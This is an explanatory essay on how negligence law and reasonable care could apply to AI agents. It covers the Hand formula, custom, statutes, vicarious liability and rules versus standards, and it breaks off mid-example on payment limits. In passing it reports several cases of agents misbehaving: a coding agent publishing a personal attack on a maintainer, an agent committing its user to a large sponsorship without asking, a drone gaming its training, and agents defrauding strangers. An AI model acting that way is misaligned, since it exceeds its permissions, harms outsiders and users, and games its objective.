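# Judging AI agents by reasonable care rather than fixed rules

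## What is reasonable care, and how does it differ from a fixed rule?

Reasonable care is the amount of caution that a sensible person would take, in a given situation, to avoid hurting others. Courts in Britain, the United States and other common-law countries use it as their main test of liability for accidents. Someone who causes harm by taking less care than that must pay for the harm. Lawyers call this liability negligence. It is part of tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation without having a contract with whoever caused the injury. A fixed rule sets out in advance what people must do. When a legislature sets a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, for example, nobody has to ask afterwards what a sensible driver would have done.

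The choice between reasonable care and fixed rules now arises for AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act in the world, for example by driving, buying, publishing or running code. Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) observes that these systems often work with little or no human oversight and that their decisions, like people's, will sometimes be wrong. Courts will then have to decide whether the companies that build and deploy them should pay. Ramakrishnan expects ordinary tort law to be the main law governing advanced AI in the United States until legislatures regulate its development more heavily. In the UK, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues legal statements on new technology, sees no conceptual reason why negligence cannot apply to harm from AI, though its statement does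 not bind the courts.

### What a claimant has to prove

A claim in negligence has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The claimant must show that each is more likely than not.

Whether a duty of care exists is seldom in dispute. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that modern American courts hold that nearly everyone owes others a general duty not to create unreasonable risks. But a passer-by need not rescue a stranger, and people ordinarily need not stop third parties from doing harm. The second exception could matter a good deal when a stranger misuses someone else's AI agent.

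Breach is conduct that falls below the required standard of care, and most of the law in this section concerns it.

To prove causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the connection between them was not too remote or unforeseeable. When a driverless car hits a highway barrier, few people will doubt that the car's driving caused the crash, but the developer may still argue that the extra safety measures it left out would not have prevented it. Choi gives little weight to the argument that an AI model's unpredictability breaks the chain of causation between developer and victim. A developer that releases a volatile system without proper controls can foresee the general kind of harm, even if it cannot foresee the particular accident.

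Damage means an actual injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, but no one can sue him for negligence. The injury usually has to be to a person's body or property. American courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss, such as lost profits, reasoning that people should deal with those losses by contract. An agent that places bad orders could therefore cost a stranger a lot of money without making anyone liable for negligence.

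The Judicial Council of California's model verdict form, *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2025), presents these elements to jurors as a list of questions. Jurors first decide whether the defendant was negligent, and they stop if the answer is no. Otherwise, they decide whether the negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm.

### The prudent man and the hay rick

To decide whether there was a breach, a court must compare the defendant's conduct with a standard. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, in January 1837, an English court rejected the defendant's own honest best as that standard.

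The defendant had built a hay rick near the edge of his land, and people discussed whether the hay would catch fire because of its condition. They warned him repeatedly over five weeks. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through it, which may have made things worse. The rick ignited by itself, and the fire spread to his barn and stables and then to the plaintiff's cottages, which it destroyed.

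The trial judge told the jury that the defendant had to show the reasonable caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial. They said the judge should have asked only whether their client had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since nobody should be held liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. They also complained that "ordinary prudence" was too uncertain a measure. The court refused a new trial. Chief Justice Tindal replied that the lawyers' own test would be less certain, because judgment differs from one person to the next and would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", whereas juries had always managed to say what a prudent man would have done.

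Hurwitz and Lu (2026) note in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that law teachers commonly present *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837) as the first case on the modern reasonable person. But the judges thought they were applying an old standard, which Tindal took from earlier cases on borrowed goods. The facts also were not a clean test of honest stupidity, because Mr Justice Vaughan thought it obvious that the defendant had his insurance in mind.

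Lawyers call the resulting test objective because it compares conduct with an external standard. This makes it easier to apply to machines, since a court can compare what an agent did with what a careful person would have done without first settling what, if anything, the agent believed or intended. The people who build agents face the same test. Choi notes that a newly licensed teenager and a professional racing driver are held to the same standard, and expects courts to treat AI developers likewise, so even an unpaid hobbyist could not use ignorance of a commonly used safety technique as a defense. But nobody would expect the hobbyist to have adopted last month's research.

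The test for reasonable care stays the same, but the amount of care it requires varies. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), which the state's judges give to jurors as an instruction, a person is negligent if they do something a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or fail to do something such a person would do. According to the notes, due care must match the risk. Jurors have to work out for themselves how much care a given risk requires.

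### Weighing a precaution

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, tried to spell out how care should match risk. On 4 January 1944, the barge *Anna C* was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied outside it. Two men from a tug readjusted its mooring lines badly, and all six barges drifted away. The *Anna C* ran into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge and sank it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after the barge, had gone ashore at five the previous afternoon, 21 hours earlier. If his absence counted as carelessness by the barge's owner, the owner would have to bear part of its own loss.

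Hand went through about a century of decisions on absent bargees and found no general rule in them. He thought there could not be one. The owner's duty depends on three quantities that change with the place and the hour: the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the injury if she does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is careless if

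B < P × L

Hand gave no figures for this. The figures in the table are invented, and P there is the chance that the barge breaks loose and sinks while nobody is aboard.

| Situation | B: cost of keeping the bargee aboard | P | L | P × L | Careless to leave the barge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours, crowded harbour | $8 | 1 in 1,000 | $40,000 | $40 | Yes |
| Calm night, same harbour | $12 | 1 in 10,000 | $40,000 | $4 | No |
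| Night with a storm forecast | $12 | 1 in 2,000 | $40,000 | $20 | Yes |

The table assumes that a bargee on board would always save the barge. Real precautions are less reliable, so B should be compared with only the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. Hand accepted that the bargee could not have stopped the *Anna C* from breaking loose, because the tug's men would have ignored his protests; he could only have found the leak and called for help. If he would have saved her three times in four, his presence in working hours is worth $30 instead of $40, still far more than $8. If he would have saved her only one time in ten, it is worth $4, and the owner could reasonably have let him go.

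Hand ruled only that, in a harbour where tugs were constantly shifting barges, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had some excuse for being absent. He did not decide whether one was also needed at night. He also counted things in the burden that have no obvious price, remarking that the barge must not be "the bargee's prison". The owner recovered all of the damage from the collision but only two thirds of the loss from the sinking. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 405. Comparative Fault of Plaintiff* (2026), jurors similarly set the claimant's share of responsibility as a percentage, and the judge reduces the damages by that percentage.

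The Hand formula makes the trade-off explicit, but it is not the legal definition of reasonable care. Hand introduced the algebra with the word "possibly", and California's basic instruction to jurors contains no such formula. The formula appeals to people designing machines because a machine could run the calculation if someone supplied the probabilities and put a price on injuries.

### What everyone else does

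Defendants often say they did what everyone in their trade does. Hand had dealt with that defence fifteen years earlier, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York each lost a barge in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts by radio twice a day. Four other tows had sheltered at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the morning report, and the evening report was worse. The masters of the two tugs heard neither report because the only radio receivers aboard were their own private sets, which did not work. Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with receivers.

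Hand held the tugs liable anyway. An adequate radio set cost little, was reasonably reliable and gave a great deal of protection. He wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. This famous passage went further than the case needed, since Hand also found no settled custom among the tugs, only some of which had radios.

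Custom therefore counts as evidence. A defendant who followed common practice can point to it as a sign of prudence, and a claimant can use the same practice to show that a precaution was feasible. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that custom among AI companies deserves much weight even as evidence, because custom is valuable when it reflects a trade's experience, and the AI industry is too young to have much.

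In medicine and law, courts instead ask whether the practitioner followed an established practice of the profession, and where there are several schools of thought, following a minority one is enough. Choi suggests that this "customary care" may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonable care, because their methods change quickly and experts disagree about them. Hurwitz and Lu point out that courts mostly reserve it for self-regulating professions, whose members can also lose their licences, and that computer science is not one of these. That seems a serious difficulty. Choi's version would still catch plainly unacceptable practices, but would otherwise let a lagging industry set its own test, which Hand refused to do, with no licensing board as a further check.

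Custom can also shift towards using AI. Mishcon de Reya reports that the UK taskforce warns professionals they could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. Their position would be much like that of the tug owner without a radio.

### What a statute settles

Sometimes a statute specifies the conduct required. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself establish breach of the duty of care, provided that the legislature meant to protect people like the claimant against the kind of harm that happened. The claimant still has to prove causation and damage. The standard example is *Martin v. Herzog*, a 1920 New York case about a law requiring lights on vehicles at night.

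New York's courts soon set limits. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a practitioner without a medical licence had injured a patient, and the appeal court held that the missing licence did not show the treatment was careless. Hurwitz and Lu think an AI company might be able to make a similar argument if it ignored the technical specifications recognised under the European Union's AI Act but followed comparable ones from elsewhere. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), the court excused people who had broken a traffic statute, because obeying it would have put them in more danger.

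Breaking a statute hurts a defendant much more than obeying it helps him. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still be careless. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 700. Basic Standard of Care* (2025) adds a standard to the Vehicle Code's rules by requiring drivers to use reasonable care, keep a lookout and control their speed. Lawyers say that a statute sets only a minimum. Legislators write for the ordinary case, and often for one particular danger. The radio statute in force when the tugs lost their barges concerned transmitters for calling for help, and Hand thought it had no bearing on whether a tug should carry a receiver.

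The main exception in American law is preemption, where federal law displaces state tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that certain claims about medical devices that had passed the federal approval process were preempted, because Congress had expressly provided for it. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court refused to infer preemption for drug labels. Hurwitz and Lu write that many AI companies that ask for official standards probably hope for this protection, and will not get it unless a legislature expressly grants it. In the fairly small set of reported technology cases they surveyed, compliance with a published standard was almost never conclusive, and non-compliance was rarely enough by itself. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a crash involving the company's Autopilot system, the judge allowed Tesla to rely on the car industry's published levels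 of driving automation, but the jury ordered it to pay more than $240 million.

### Rules and standards

Reasonable care is a standard, meaning a norm whose content courts or officials settle case by case, often after the event. "Drive carefully" is another example. The content of a rule, such as a speed limit, is fixed before anyone acts. The word "standard" causes some confusion because engineers also use it for published technical specifications, many of which consist of rules.

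A statute can set a standard rather than a rule. The American workplace-safety statute includes a general requirement that workplaces be safe, and courts have to work out what that means much as they work out reasonable care. Judges can also turn a standard into a rule by deciding similar cases the same way often enough, and Hand's ruling on bargees in daylight hours goes partway toward doing so. American railways moved fully from a standard to formal rules. Hurwitz and Lu describe how nineteenth-century courts first judged railway accidents without a formal code, how a trade association then wrote specifications for couplers, brakes and signals, and how federal regulators eventually adopted them.

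Governments and standards bodies are writing specifications for AI before there is much experience of accidents, which is unusual. So far, these specifications are closer to standards than to rules. Choi gives the example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which lists principles such as safety, fairness and explainability but leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to "human judgment".

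### Liability without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. The barge owner in the table would therefore pay for a sinking on the calm night too, even though keeping a bargee aboard would have cost more than it was worth. Courts have used strict liability for activities whose dangers people did not yet understand, and Hurwitz and Lu give early aviation as the usual example. Choi concedes that critics who think AI isn't ready for public release have reason to prefer strict liability. Whether it would give developers better incentives is a separate and harder question.

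Product liability falls on the makers and sellers of a product with a defect in its manufacture, design, or warnings. Sugarman (2020) traces the American case for making this liability strict to Justice Roger Traynor's opinion in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). Choi writes that, in practice, courts now decide most product claims by tests of reasonableness that closely resemble negligence. It is also uncertain whether an AI system counts as a product when its developer's staff keep managing and servicing it while people use it.

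Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong that another committed while acting for it. An employer pays when an employee carelessly injures someone in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and trained the employee carefully. The UK taskforce says that English law cannot treat an AI agent like an employee in this way, because only a legal person can commit the original wrong, and an AI is not one. A firm can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses an AI. Some duties are also "non-delegable", such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. A hospital that used an AI to carry out that duty would probably have to pay for the harm even if it had been careful in adopting the AI. Outside those cases, someone harmed by an AI agent has to show that a person or company was careless, a product was defective or a contract was broken.

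### A guide to conduct and a test of who pays

People who propose reasonable care for AI agents may want it either as a guide to how an agent should act or as a test of who pays for any harm afterwards. A guide has to be usable before the agent acts, with the information available at that moment. A court applies the test months or years later, when it knows how things turned out, and it needs evidence of what happened and a defendant who can pay.

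In *Carroll Towing*, one person made the decision and another party paid for it. The bargee decided whether to go ashore, and three years later his employer had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. With an AI agent the separation is complete, because no court can make the agent pay for what it decides. An agent may do something that no careful person would do, even though its developer tested it thoroughly. By the standard of reasonable care that act is careless, but a court asking whether the developer was negligent might well leave the loss with the victim. A developer may also skip testing altogether, and if the agent happens to hurt nobody, there is no victim to bring a suit.

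## Whose care is being judged: the agent's, its developer's or its user's?

An AI agent cannot pay damages, so calling it careless compensates no one until a court holds a person or company responsible for what it did. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot, which had promised a customer a discount, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline give the discount (Lior, 2024, *Holding AI Accountable*). A 2025 California statute also stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

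That leaves open who should pay, and for whose mistake. A court could judge the agent's conduct as if a person had done the same thing, and hold a company liable for it. It could instead ask whether the developer took reasonable care in building and releasing the model, or whether the deployer took reasonable care in putting the agent into service and the user in giving it a task. These approaches can lead to different results for the same accident.

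### Judging the agent's act

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, wanted courts to judge what the machine did and ignore how its makers designed it. He worried that the law discourages automation even where it would save lives, because the victim of a human driver has to prove negligence, while the supplier of a machine that causes the same crash probably faces strict liability. Abbott would therefore let a supplier prove that its machine is safer on average than a person. After that, a victim would have to show that the machine's act was careless. The test would cover only work that a person could do, so in a driverless taxi it would apply to the driving software but not the engine. The manufacturer and the rest of the supply chain would pay. Abbott considered making the owner pay instead, but owners may be the most likely victims, and manufacturers are better placed to make the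 machine safer.

Lior compares the agent to an employee and would make a company vicariously liable for it. Employers can insure against that liability, and the prospect of paying encourages them to choose, train and supervise people carefully. The rule also protects victims when the employee has no money, and an AI agent never has any. For Lior, the employer is whoever is best able to monitor and direct the agent. At first this will often be the developer, but as agents spread it will more often be the operator or owner. If several parties shared control, the victim could collect the full damages from any of them.

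These proposals would change companies' liability in opposite directions. Abbott's would relieve suppliers of the strict liability he thinks they now face. Lior's would make companies pay more often than they do under ordinary negligence, because an employer's own care is no defence. Her proposal would also require courts to accept that a machine can commit a wrong, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce says English law does not allow. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects many American courts to be reluctant to accept it.

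If a delivery driver abandons his round to visit a friend across town, lawyers call the detour a frolic, and his employer is not liable for a crash on the way. Lior argues that AI agents have no frolics, because they exist only to carry out tasks that people gave them. Ramakrishnan imagines a user who sends an agent to buy party supplies, and the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. Treating the fraud as part of the job would stretch the employer rule a long way. Lior's description fits a single-purpose machine better than a general agent. But there is a practical reason for her conclusion, because the victim of an agent's frolic might have nobody to sue, while the victim of an employee's frolic can still sue the employee.

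### When the agent was careful and the developer was not

Ramakrishnan's main objection to judging the agent is that its developer can be at fault even when the agent did nothing wrong. Suppose a model tells a user that a certain mushroom is edible, and the user eats it and becomes very ill. If the model made up the answer, a court might compare it to a professional who invents facts for a client. But if the model found the answer in a reference database that its developer had attached to it, the court would have to decide whether the model should have trusted its developer. If that trust was reasonable, the model was careful, and the developer escapes vicarious liability for bad information it supplied.

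Ramakrishnan thinks this is absurd. He concedes that the First Amendment might protect the developer anyway, since a federal appeals court refused in 1991 to hold a publisher liable for errors in a mushroom encyclopedia. But he sees no reason why the developer's liability should depend on where the model got its answer.

In another of Ramakrishnan's cases, a developer offers several models on one website. A user's conversation with one model, M1, suggests that she is suicidal, and M1 keeps a record of it. A week later she returns and asks a different model, M2, about tall buildings nearby, and M2 tells her. M1 would arguably have been careless to answer, but M2 had no information about her, so the developer's liability depends on which model she used. He says the court should ask whether the developer ought to have watched for such signs and stopped all its models from helping her. Treating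 everything on the website as one agent would not solve the problem, because a developer could then reduce its liability by running two websites.

Both cases show that a court can't look only at the agent, but they give less reason for never looking at it. An employer who gives a careful clerk a faulty reference book also escapes vicarious liability, and courts instead hold the employer liable for its own negligence. Employers have long faced both vicarious liability claims and claims for their own negligence.

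Ramakrishnan replies that adding vicarious liability could distort developers' choices. A developer worried about hackers might train its model to refuse suspicious requests, or it might check users' identities and give approved users a version that answers readily. The identity checks may prevent more harm, but the version that answers readily looks more careless, so the developer has a reason to choose refusals. This seems fixable, because a court could take into account that the model's users had passed a check. Similarly, a pharmacist who fills a prescription without questioning the patient is not careless, because a doctor has already done the checking.

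The employer comparison fits less well when anyone can download the model. Once a stranger is running the model on his own computer, it no longer acts for its developer. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a charity that gives a young man job training and is not responsible for what he later does while working for someone else. He also doubts that courts could find a sensible baseline for judging the "carelessness" of an agent that does many kinds of work.

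### Harms that ordinary negligence misses

Judging the agent's act has one large advantage, which Ramakrishnan concedes: it can help victims who suffered no injury to body or property.

If a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable and the agent defrauds a stranger to do it, the developer may not be liable, even if it tested the agent carelessly. The stranger's loss is purely financial, and a developer ordinarily has no duty to prevent such losses. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court rejected a negligence claim by a lender who had lost money relying on a careless audit, because the accountants had no special relationship with the lender. Ramakrishnan points out that the same doctrine applies to a stock trader whose parrot escapes and says plausible things about the market. Anyone who invests on the parrot's advice has no claim, and the doctrine treats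 the fraudulent agent the same way.

He finds the same gap when a chatbot draws a child into sexual conversation and causes severe distress, and when a shop's security agent locks in an innocent customer. If a person had done these things, the victim could often sue for an intentional wrong such as deceit or false imprisonment. Treating the agent as an employee would let the victim bring that claim against a company.

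Ramakrishnan would rather fill the gap by extending negligence. He wants courts to recognise that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents whose acts would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a person committed them. He argues in part that a developer is even closer to the wrongdoing than an employer, because it made the agent rather than just hiring it. He also relies on *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee, even though the loss was purely financial. Unlike vicarious liability, this duty could extend to a testing firm or data supplier whose gross carelessness contributed to the harm.

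Under this proposal, a court would still have to judge the agent's act as if a person had done it, to decide whether the duty applied. The developer would pay only if it had also been careless.

### The developer's care, and who sets the standard

A court judging the developer would look at how it trained, tested and monitored the model, and at its decision to release it. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, is suing OpenAI on this basis among others. It alleges that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. The same approach works when nobody has sold anything, for example when thieves steal a dangerous model that its developer failed to secure.

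The standard of care a developer must meet depends partly on who sets it. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) asks whether developers should be held to ordinary reasonable care or to the professional standard that courts apply to doctors, under which following the custom of one's peers is enough. Choi argues that the professional standard is neither higher nor lower, since a profession may demand more or less of its members than a jury would.

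He would reserve it for work that meets three conditions:

- practitioners must rely on judgment because the science is unsettled
- competent practitioners still get bad results
- society depends on the service

A licensing system is not among them. Choi points out that courts gave doctors this treatment when medicine had little prestige and was full of infighting. At least historically, that is a fair answer to Hurwitz and Lu's objection that computer science is not a self-regulating profession.

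AI development meets the first condition only in part. Conventional programmers write every line for a purpose, but a learning algorithm sets most of a neural network's contents automatically from data. The developer still chooses the algorithm, the data and the training settings, often by trial and error. Choi thinks this points towards treating developers as professionals, as does the fact that even competent developers' models make harmful mistakes. But in 2024 he did not think society depended on AI services. He compared them to early air travel and concluded that strict liability was best for the time being. Later, courts could use the professional standard where experts still disagreed and ordinary reasonable care where they had reached a consensus.

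His answer on dependence is probably the most outdated. By 2026 Ramakrishnan was describing models working as programmers, research assistants and customer-service representatives, though common use doesn't necessarily make a service essential.

In a review of Choi's article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Rebecca Crootof shows how much the choice between ordinary reasonable care and a professional standard could matter to OpenAI. In March 2023 the company published an account of harms its model might cause and its attempts to reduce them. Under ordinary reasonable care, that document would help show that the harms were foreseeable, and a jury could decide that OpenAI had done too little about them. If a professional standard applied, OpenAI could reply that it was doing more than most of its peers.

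Crootof also warns that a judge's choice of standard can become a precedent that is hard to undo. She suggests that courts need not apply one standard to everything a developer does. Even in medicine, a pharmacist who accidentally misfills a prescription faces the ordinary standard. A court might likewise defer to experts on how to train a model, but let jurors decide for themselves whether a company should have ignored a month of complaints.

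### The user's care

Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, starts from the idea that people remain responsible for the tools they use. A doctor who relies on software to choose a treatment still owes the patient reasonable care. If all liability moved to the software's maker, Selbst writes, professionals could "disclaim their duties of care by buying a fancier computer".

Judging the user's care works well for mistakes that the user can see. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The court sanctioned the lawyers, who could have looked the cases up. Yao would shift some of the blame to the developer if the system had presented the invented cases as real without warning.

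People often use AI because it finds patterns that they cannot. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move so odd that one expert took it for a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. A doctor who receives a surprising diagnosis from an AI may likewise be unable to tell an error from an insight. Courts do not require the impossible, so if it was reasonable to use the tool, she was probably not negligent, and the patient bears the loss. Selbst worries that AI may reduce the number of injuries while leaving more of the remaining victims without a negligence claim.

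People are bad at watching a machine that usually works and then taking over in an emergency, and doctors who get too many automated warnings begin to ignore them. Courts could demand unusual vigilance from the people supervising these systems, which would discourage their use, or accept ordinary human attention, which would leave more victims uncompensated. Selbst borrows the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver.

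Selbst was writing mainly about software that advises people, and he assumed that a person would catch its wildest errors. He retells a story about a drone learning to fly to the middle of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, its trainers switched it off and carried it back to the middle, so it learned to leave on purpose. A human pilot would have ignored a computer's instruction to leave the circle.

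No person operates an autonomous agent while it works, so the user has to take care beforehand, when deciding which tasks to hand over, what the agent may spend or publish, and when it must stop and ask.

### Two incidents from 2026

Yao tries to divide responsibility by asking who planned the step that caused the harm, and distinguishes three cases. In tool use, a person controls every step, and ordinary product law applies. In joint planning, a person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and a person acts on it. In drift, the agent adopts a goal that nobody gave it.

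A court would classify the harmful step by reading the agent's log. It would check whether a person had set a goal and whether the logged steps connect that goal to the harm. It would also check whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent did something risky, such as making a binding commitment, without asking first.

If the agent chose a bad means to the user's goal, Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor and specifies only the result. Such a client is usually not liable for the contractor's methods. If the agent drifted from the goal, Yao treats it as being on a frolic, meaning that it acted outside the work it was given, so the user owes nothing and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. The contractor comparison does more to explain why the user is not liable than why the developer is, since a human contractor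 would be liable for his own mistakes. Yao answers that the developer resembles a firm that gave the contractor dangerous tools without limiting their use.

Yao cites an incident from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

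Yao classes this as joint planning because the sponsorship was a means to the goal Heyneman set. In Yao's view, a request for meetings does not authorise a five-figure payment. The developer or deployer might be liable if it let the agent make such commitments without capping its spending or requiring confirmation. Heyneman might bear part of the loss if he knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to pay.

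Comparing the agent to an employee does little to help Heyneman. A human assistant who made that deal overnight without calling him would look careless, but employers are liable to outsiders for their assistants' carelessness, and here the likely employer was Heyneman himself, who lost the money. The rule on purely financial loss would be an obstacle to a negligence claim against the developer, so his contract with the provider may matter more. Ramakrishnan says that when a customer-service model makes a mistaken offer, its developer currently owes no duty, in tort or contract, to a customer who loses money by relying on it, though he thinks perhaps it should.

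The other incident harmed an outsider. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The agent ran in a setup like OpenClaw, software for agents that work over long periods. Its operator had reportedly given it few instructions, let it look for bugs, submit fixes, reply to comments and write a blog, and had not read the post before it appeared.

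Judging the agent's act helps the victim here. If a person had published false and damaging claims, the maintainer could sue for defamation, whereas only some courts have recognised a general duty to take care of other people's reputations. Under Lior's test, the operator, who chose the agent's work and could have supervised it, would probably count as the employer.

The operator's care also looks poor. Selbst's doctor may be unable to spot a wrong diagnosis, but anyone who read the post could have seen that it attacked a named person. The developers' care is harder to assess, because the model and the software that let it publish unsupervised may have come from different developers.

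Yao divides the incident into stages. Handing over the work was joint planning, writing the attack was closer to drift, and publishing it was again a risky step that the agent took without asking. The middle classification is debatable, because the agent's job included getting code accepted, and pressuring a maintainer could be a means to that end, though a bad one. If a court did call it drift, Yao's general rule would release the operator from liability, which would reward lax supervision. Yao avoids that result in this case by making the operator's liability depend on how much freedom the operator knowingly gave the agent and whether the operator ignored warning signs.

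## When should an agent follow a rule, and when should it use judgment?

Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how much to settle in advance. The operator of the coding agent could have given it a fixed rule, such as never publishing anything about a named person without approval, or told it to take care and left it to work out what that meant. American courts faced much the same choice in the 1920s and 1930s, in cases about drivers who crossed railway lines.

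### Stop, get out and look

A train going at least 60 miles an hour killed Nathan Goodman in daylight as he drove a truck over a railway crossing he knew well. His widow said he had no practical view past a railway building near the line until he was about 20 feet from the first rail. He had already slowed to five or six miles an hour. A jury found for her, but in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927) the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near "must stop and get out of his vehicle", although he will not often have to do more than stop and look. Holmes accepted that juries usually decide what due care requires, but he thought courts should settle the question once and for all where the answer was clear.

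The same question arose seven years later in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934). John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, had to cross four tracks. A string of box cars on the first track blocked his view of the main line. He stopped, looked and listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on, still listening. A passenger train hit him. The lower courts ruled against him without letting a jury decide, because he had not got out to look.

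The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for a jury. Justice Benjamin Cardozo considered what would have happened if Pokora had obeyed the rule. A train travelling at 30 miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so one might arrive after he looked but before he had walked back and driven onto the line. The railway might shunt the box cars into his truck if he left it on the first track, and if he left it by the kerb, the longer walk would make his observations worthless. He might do better to press forward with all his senses alert.

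Cardozo left the result in *Goodman* alone, since Goodman had 18 feet of clear road in which he could have seen the train. But Cardozo abolished the duty to get out of the vehicle. Hardly any driver took that precaution, so the rule was not based on experience, and he put it among "rules artificially developed, and imposed from without". He also warned against judging extraordinary situations by tests that suit ordinary ones.

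Another fixed rule at the same crossing made much more sense. An Illinois statute required every locomotive to sound a bell or whistle from at least a quarter of a mile before a road crossing until it reached the crossing. Trains approach crossings in much the same way each time, ringing a bell takes almost no effort, and drivers can plan on hearing it. Cardozo counted Pokora's trust in that signal in his favour. A driver's approach to the crossing varies far more, depending on the view, the traffic and the layout of the tracks.

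### What rules and standards cost

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two approaches. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to work out its content beforehand. A standard costs more to use, because people have to work out what it requires before they act, and a court has to work it out again afterwards. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

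Frequent and uniform conduct therefore favours rules, because the legislature pays for writing the rule once and everyone saves each time they use it. For rare and varied conduct, the legislature could spend a great deal on provisions that nobody ever needs. A simplified version fits on one line. Suppose that writing the rule costs F more than writing the standard, that people will make N decisions under it, that the rule saves a per decision in working out what to do, and that its cruder fit loses e per decision in extra mistakes. The rule is better if

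F < N × (a − e)

Suppose a company could write a detailed rule on customer refunds for $50,000. The rule would save five cents per refund compared with case-by-case judgment, but its extra mistakes would cost two cents per refund. It would pay for itself after about 1.7 million refunds. If the extra mistakes cost ten cents per refund, it would never pay for itself.

Kaplow also separates the question of when a norm's content is settled from how complex the norm is. Keeping rules simple causes much of what critics often complain about, which is that rules forbid harmless acts and allow harmful ones. A speed limit could vary with fog, traffic and tyre condition and still be a rule, if someone settled all of it in advance. Legislatures don't write speed limits like that, because drivers could not remember them.

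### One model, millions of decisions

An AI model can read many pages of instructions before every decision, so a developer can give it far more complicated rules than a legislature could give drivers. The rules also govern so many decisions that the effort of writing them is trivial when spread across them all. But rules save less effort for a model than for a person, because a model can use judgment almost as easily as it can follow a rule. The choice between rules and judgment therefore depends mostly on which approach's mistakes do more harm.

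Some legal scholars have suggested that the distinction between rules and standards will eventually disappear, because an algorithm could consider every circumstance and set a separate threshold for each driver on each occasion. Rane (2024), who reports this idea in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, is wary of it, mainly because it would let algorithms decide guilt. Using such an algorithm to guide an agent's own conduct is less alarming, but somebody would still have to tell it what to aim for.

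A thousand drivers at Pokora's crossing would decide separately, and some would wait, but a thousand copies of one model would tend to do the same thing. The model's judgment then works like an unwritten rule. For this reason, Anthropic uses its constitution for Claude, which sets out how it wants the model to think and behave, to ask Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

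Every copy of an agent can therefore make the same bad judgment on the same day. The developer can also correct every copy, which no court could do with drivers. Attackers can try one wording after another until they find one that works on every copy. Written rules are simpler to get around, since anyone who learns that an agent asks its user about payments over $200 can charge $199 to avoid the check.

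### A limit on payments

Suppose an agent buys things for a small office, and its user tells it to ask before paying more than $200. Each question takes up $2 worth of the user's time. Assume for now that the user always spots a mistaken payment when the agent asks about it. A question is then worth asking if

$2 < chance of a mistake × loss from the mistake

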